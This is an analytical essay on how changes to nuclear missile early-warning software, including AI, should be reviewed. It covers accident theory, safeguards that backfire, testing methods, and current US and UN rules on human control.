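Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so even a small added risk matters. Suppose a change to warning software adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a mistaken launch, and the resulting war would kill 100 million people. That is an expected 1,000 deaths a year, and regulators would ground an aircraft fleet over a fault that killed that many people.

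Warning software does not launch weapons, and most of its errors would lead to no more than a conference call. Missing a real attack could also be catastrophic. The high stakes are therefore a reason to examine any change closely, including one that adds an operator or slows a warning down, but not a reason to favour people over software.

Real use also gives almost no feedback on the most important question, which is whether the crew and the software together would recognise an attack. It does soon show engineers whether a changed filter recognises test launches. No simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The paper recommends the precautionary principle, under which whoever wants a change has to show that it is safe.

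Software that judges attacks gets no feedback about them, which is a good reason to be stricter with it than with software that recognises rocket motors. But operators get no feedback about attacks either, so the lack of feedback is not a strong reason to leave everything as it is.

### When a safeguard causes the accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design, not because they happen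 often.

Missile warning is both complex and tightly coupled, because its software is enormous and its crews have only minutes to assess a launch. Perrow thought these two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation, since complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures that everyone follows at once. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater had much the same worry about NORAD's training.

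Scott Sagan, who investigated the NORAD alerts, applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In several of his cases, a safeguard helped cause the problem. During the Cuban missile crisis, American commanders hurriedly turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to watch for missiles. On 28 October 1962 its operators told NORAD that a missile was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. The predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon.

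In the 1960s the Strategic Air Command also kept a bomber in the air near the warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the bomber's crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base while carrying four hydrogen bombs. Their conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion close to the base could have cut off contact with both the radar and the bomber and given commanders evidence of a nuclear blast, roughly as an attack would have.

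In a later essay, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan described how extra safeguards can backfire. One fault may disable them all. People may check less carefully because they assume somebody else is checking, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

The false missile warnings of June 1980 also came from a safeguard, the messages NORAD sent to check that its lines worked. A merged display of satellite, radar and intelligence data could go wrong in a similar way. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned that such a display "may create false confidence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

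None of this proves that adding safeguards usually makes things worse. Sagan looked for failures, and the archives contain little record of the many times a backup worked. In the worked calculation, a second sensor made an alert much more trustworthy even when the two sensors shared a fault. It makes sense to check how a safeguard could cause new failures before installing it, though installing it will often still be the right choice.

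### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. All looked complex and tightly coupled, yet they had far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. The researchers thought this was because leaders put safety first, people trained constantly and checked each other's work, and authority moved to whoever could see the problem. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. These organisations also studied small errors before they became large ones.

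The American missile warning system partly fits this description. In 1979 and 1980, officers at several command posts compared their data and concluded that warnings of an attack were false, and NORAD then fixed many of the faults. Sagan accepted that American nuclear forces had an impressive safety record, but he found more near misses than he had expected and thought some had ended safely through luck. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had never promised that good organisation would prevent every accident.

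The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears, and mostly about learning. A carrier's crew lands aircraft every day and finds out immediately when something goes wrong. Warning crews get that kind of practice at tracking missiles but not at recognising an attack. People also have to report their mistakes before anyone can learn from them, and Sagan found that military organisations often hid near misses or explained them away.

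The Berkeley group's findings are encouraging for anyone who wants to improve a warning system, but they do not support removing operators. The organisations it studied did well in large part because they had overlapping checks, and an operator with independent data is one of those checks.

### Where the saved minutes go

Perrow noticed that radar allowed ships to sail faster in fog. This helped them keep to schedule but gave up some of the safety that radar could have added, and ships with working radar continued to collide.

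Faster warning software could have the same effect. If it cuts an assessment from three minutes to a few seconds, commanders could give the saved time to the president, let operators use it to check the data, or expect everyone to act sooner. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, a blog post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Higgins (2025) recommends using AI to create more time, but fears that states will rush to automate and speed up their responses. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, asks in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) what human control would mean if people had to rely on AI just to keep up.

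This outcome is avoidable. Software does not change how long a missile takes to arrive, so written procedures can settle who gets the minutes it saves. Reviewers could ask to see those procedures and time crews in exercises to check whether they follow them. The pressure to act sooner would be harder to resist if a rival were also speeding up.

### How a rival might react

A program that distinguishes forest fires from rocket motors does not threaten anyone. Better warning can even make war less likely, because an enemy has less reason to attempt a surprise attack if the other side will detect it in time.

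Warning software that combines satellite images, live video and intelligence reports might also help to find missile launchers before they fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that AI able to track another country's nuclear forces could start an arms race if that country doubted that enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. In a crisis, that country might also be more tempted to strike first.

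A rival cannot inspect the software, so it will react to what it believes the software does. It may assume that a system with human operators is automatic, and governments have no agreed way to prove otherwise. This is probably the weakest argument for scrutinizing a false-track filter, but it deserves a proper assessment for the broad system that the Pentagon requested in September 2026.

### What scrutiny costs

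Old systems also fail, and the longer a change is under review, the longer their errors remain. NORAD got its separate test centre only after simulated missiles had appeared on live screens. Sometimes the old system cannot be kept, because ground software has to change when the satellites do.

In a January 2026 memo on military AI, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The memo covers AI across the Pentagon, where a slow rollout may well do more harm than a few bad summaries. His rule is much harder to defend for missile warning, but this objection to extra scrutiny still needs a quantitative answer.

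Take the earlier example of a warning system that causes 0.12 false alarms a year with its operator. Suppose a new arrangement would halve that to 0.06, but there is a 10% chance that it contains a hidden flaw and will cause one false alarm every year instead. Suppose also that a review would find and fix any flaw before installation:

| Choice (illustration) | Expected false alarms in ten years |
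|---|---|
| Keep the old system | 1.20 |
| Install the new one now; nobody ever finds the flaw | 1.54 |
| Install the new one now; engineers fix any flaw after a year | 0.69 |
| Review for two years, then install | 0.72 |
| Review for five years, then install | 0.90 |

The objection is right if flaws show up quickly, because a two-year review is then slightly worse than installing the system and repairing it. But if flaws stay hidden, installing the system without a review is worse than never upgrading. A flaw that causes a false alarm every year would almost certainly be noticed, but one that discards real launches or appears only in a crisis might not be. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on faults that ordinary use would not reveal, and the review should not take five years.

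The case for hurrying is also weaker than the memo suggests. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The request for warning software followed in September, but a review started now would probably delay little that is ready to use.

### One standard for old and new

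Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials to test whether a cheaper or more convenient treatment is worse than the established one it might replace by more than a margin fixed in advance. A proposed warning system could be compared with the current one in the same way, separately for false alarms and for missed launches, so that an improvement in one could not hide a decline in performance on the other.

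This comparison is feasible for ordinary launches. If the old and new systems each missed 1% of 5,000 launches in a year, and their misses were independent, testers could conclude with 95% confidence that the new system's miss rate is at most a third of a percentage point higher than the old one's. They would need another source, such as radar or an announcement by the country that fired the missile, to identify launches that both systems missed.

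Neither system has a record of detecting real attacks, so an equal standard leaves both unproven. The existing system still has a legitimate advantage, because people know many of the ways it fails and have procedures for catching those failures, while a new system starts without that knowledge. This advantage shrinks whenever engineers update the software or new crews take over, so those changes should face review as well.

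Reviewers can check for prejudice by considering the reverse case, in which software has handled missile warning since 1980 with the same record as the present system, and somebody proposes replacing it with officers on night shifts. A reviewer who would want a great deal of evidence for that change should want the same amount for replacing officers with software.

### What the rules cover

Keeping AI from seizing control of nuclear weapons would not do much to prevent an unintended launch, according to War on the Rocks. Yet most official texts concentrate on the launch decision:

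| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach early warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Political promise, not a treaty | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Law | It mentions warning networks but requires human action only in carrying out the president's decisions |
| US defence act for 2026 | Law | Only through general rules for military AI |
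| Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 | Not law | The ban covers launch; the testing rules might reach further |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Adopted, but not binding | Yes, if "command, control and communications" includes warning |
| Federation of American Scientists' framework | Proposal | Yes, by name |
| NTI's fail-safe reviews | Proposal; the United States finished one review in 2024 | Yes |

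In the 2024 statement, China and the United States promised to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which does not cover the warnings that inform that decision. Software could report sunlight on clouds as an attack, with 99% confidence, and neither government would have broken the promise as long as a person decided how to respond. Scharre and Depp still call the statement a valuable first step, which is fair because China had not agreed to this with the United States before.

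France and Britain have promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". This seems to cover early warning, which informs a decision to retaliate, though "involvement" could mean as little as pressing a button to approve the software's assessment. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States also promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decisions.

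Congress chose narrower wording two years later, leaving out "informing". The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* says that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section also supports using AI to strengthen the security of early warning networks. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning while people keep the final authority over nuclear use. The section sets no test that warning software would have to pass.

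The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which the president signed on 18 December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The most relevant one, described by Basumallik and colleagues, requires the Pentagon to write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A "major" system has at least 500 users a year, so a program that only a few warning crews use could be exempt. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the exemption may cover some of the most consequential systems. Congress also dropped a Senate requirement to speed up an AI platform for threat detection and early warning in missile defence, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Nine months later, the Pentagon still asked companies for software with a similar purpose.

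The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for 2027 goes furthest. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill would also require realistic testing, a way for people to step in, manual control if the system fails, and a central record of failures and near misses. These rules are for autonomous weapons and military AI. Whether they would apply to warning software depends on how the final text defines the systems it covers. The House version is vaguer and leaves more to the Pentagon. The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, but the two chambers still had to agree on one text.

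The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is broader than any of the American texts because it demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just of launch. The Federation of American Scientists counts early warning as part of these systems, and by that definition the resolution covers it. The resolution also warns of flawed outputs, automation bias and shorter response times. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear weapons state voted for it, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* records that the United States voted against it. The countries with warning systems to review have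 therefore not accepted the one international text that clearly covers more than launch.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal, a memo by a policy fellow, would have the Pentagon, Strategic Command and the agency that maintains American warheads write a common method for assessing AI, with stricter oversight for early warning and decision support than for modelling how warheads age. Testers would watch operators use the software while tired, distracted or under pressure, and would attack the system as an enemy might. These are good tests, but the memo concentrates on the faults of generative AI, such as invented facts, while a filter for false tracks is more likely to err by discarding an unfamiliar missile. The memo also does not address how often the present system errs, and without that figure nobody can tell whether a new one is an improvement.

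NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. The reviews cover false warnings of attack, which are one of NTI's concerns. This proposal is more realistic than a treaty because a government can review its own forces without negotiating with anyone. Congress ordered an American review in 2022, and NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. According to APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, non-governmental groups have since held workshops on the idea in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain.

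The 2024 review was the first in the United States in more than thirty years. It took place before the current FORGE software entered service and before the Pentagon asked for alerts within five seconds. Williams argues that reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave largely as designed or that engineers can test them adequately. Major FORGE deliveries are due about every six months, so if reviews were decades apart, nearly all of them would enter service without review.

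### What a review would demand

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards". A review of new warning software could begin by running it beside the old system, on live data but without letting it send anything. The crew on duty should not see its output, because they might start to rely on it. A link that physically carries data in only one direction would stop the test system from putting false missiles on live screens, as one did at NORAD in 1979. The trial should last at least a year, so that it includes both equinoxes, when the sun is most likely to mislead a satellite.

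Analysts would examine every event on which the two systems disagreed and a sample of those on which they agreed, since both could be wrong. Commanders should write down beforehand which results would count as failure, because they may be tempted to explain away a bad result after spending several hundred million dollars. Crews would also have to use the software in a simulator, because people behave differently with a computer aid.

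Testers should be independent of both the contractor and the office that bought the software. They need the training data, the number of real launches in each test, and permission to feed the system false inputs. The Senate committee's bill would give this work to the Pentagon's operational test office, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Testers should also retest the software after any update that changes how it classifies tracks.

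The operator also needs a way to read the sensors without going through the new program. Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, which would help if one set of data were bad. But separately written programs often fail on the same difficult cases, so a plain display of satellite and radar readings would be a better check. Reviewers can test whether the display is independent by switching off the new program and seeing if the display still works.

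Higgins also recommends that warning systems remain able to function without AI. For that to work, designers have to plan how to return to the old software before they retire anything, because new satellites may produce data it cannot read. Somebody on duty must have the authority to turn the AI off without waiting for permission. Crews also forget skills they do not use, so they should work some shifts without the AI. The Senate committee's bill would have the Pentagon study how AI affects such skills.

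Finally, commanders should record near misses. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for regular reports on the AI tools militaries use in nuclear operations, and for independent audits. Civil aviation offers a model for getting honest reports. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential accounts of mistakes from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar record for missile warning would list every false alert, who or what caught it and how long that took, as well as every real launch the software discarded. The details would have to stay secret, but the military could publish yearly totals, as the Senate did in 1980.
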